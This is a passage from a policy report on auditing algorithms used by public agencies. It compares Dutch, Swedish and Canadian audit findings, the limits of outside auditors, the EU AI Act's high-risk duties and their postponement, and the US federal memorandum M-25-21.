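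The Dutch audits of 2022 and 2026 relied largely on documents and interviews, although the auditors also looked at the models. This approach works for spreadsheets as well as machine learning, and it can cover nine organisations in one audit. Measuring each tool's errors takes longer. An audit office with few specialists could review documents for many tools and fully test only those that can do the most harm.

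### Whether outsiders can replace an agency's own testing

Few agencies have staff who can test a model. Dutch auditors found in 2022 that the organisations they examined did not routinely have the expertise to check for bias. Hiring a statistician for every small municipality would be wasteful, but a shared team could serve many of them. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the same fraud scorecard, so a team could have warned all of them after one competent test.

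Outsiders also have less reason to hide a bad result. An employee who finds a serious fault may have to report it to the manager who bought the tool. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency designed a fairness test that its model could hardly fail, whereas the inspectorate had used a stricter one.

Outside auditors and regulators usually come late. CAS had been in use for more than six years when the Court published its audit. They also see only a fraction of the tools. The Court would need almost ten years to audit the 86 algorithms on its 2021 list at a rate of nine a year, and by then agencies would have changed or replaced many of them. Audit offices mostly just recommend changes. The six Dutch algorithms that failed stayed in use, and New York City had only partly carried out its auditors' recommendations three years later.

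The most serious objection to relying on outsiders is that they need records the agency may not have kept. More money could speed up audits, and parliament could give auditors stronger powers, but neither would supply missing records. Canada's auditors could study prison staff's overrides because the prison service had recorded both the scale's ratings and the final decisions. Sweden's inspectorate could compare the model with random selection because the agency had checked a random sample. The Dutch auditors had no such records for iTrechter.

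Of the four parts of internal audit capacity, an agency can therefore borrow only the skilled staff. It still has to secure access to the tool in its contract, collect data on outcomes and give someone the authority to stop the tool. The history of CAS supports this. The Court pointed out in 2022 that a bias check was missing, but CAS ended only after the police had reviewed it themselves. Pressure from the Court and from Amnesty International may well have contributed to that review, so the case is weak evidence that agencies can do without outside scrutiny.

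### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these checks compulsory. It lists as high-risk AI that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and AI that helps police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Systems for predicting reoffending can also be high-risk, and the Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It is less clear whether using a tool only to select claimants for a fraud check counts as judging their eligibility.

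The Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. Before first using a system, they will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and how people can complain, and notify a regulator of the results. They will also have to register their use in an EU database, where entries on policing and migration are not public. A person seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and the main reasons for it.

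Regulators will be able to demand documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also see the documentation and, if it is not enough, ask for a technical test of the system. Such a test could help an ombudsman who has no technical staff.

The record-keeping duty is weaker. Agencies must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. DUO used its risk profile for more than eleven years, so logs kept for only six months would have been of little use in finding the students it owed money.

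The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Public bodies may have longer for systems already in use, because the 2024 text gives them until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

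The Act also leaves out many simple tools, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably would not have covered the Dutch fraud scorecard. Seven of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit were technically simple, and several of those seven applied rules taken from legislation, so the Act probably excludes some of them too. An audit office can still examine tools that the Act does not cover.

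### Federal rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Public bodies at every level, as well as companies | Federal agencies |
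| Human oversight | By trained people with authority | By trained people, with safeguards suited to the risk |
| Impact assessment | Before first use, with results reported to a regulator | Before use, by the agency |
| Registration | EU database, partly closed to the public | Annual public inventory, with exceptions |
| Explanation | Right to an explanation of the system's role | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
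| When | From 2 December 2027 for the listed uses | Agencies had until April 2026 |

The American rules took effect earlier and are more specific about testing. Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, even if they cannot see the supplier's code or data. In that case, they have to test it another way, such as by submitting cases and observing the results.

The words "principal basis" leave more room for avoidance, because an agency can argue, as in California, that its officials treat a score as only one factor among many. The AI Act's exception for systems that only do preparatory work does not cover systems that profile individuals, as most scoring tools do.

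An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the American requirements for a particular use, for example if meeting them would seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. The officer and the budget office are both part of the executive branch, whereas the AI Act gives outside regulators a role.

Like Canada's Directive, the memorandum does not bind lower levels of government, so it would not have applied to Houston's school district, Michigan's unemployment agency or the health departments of Idaho and Arkansas.
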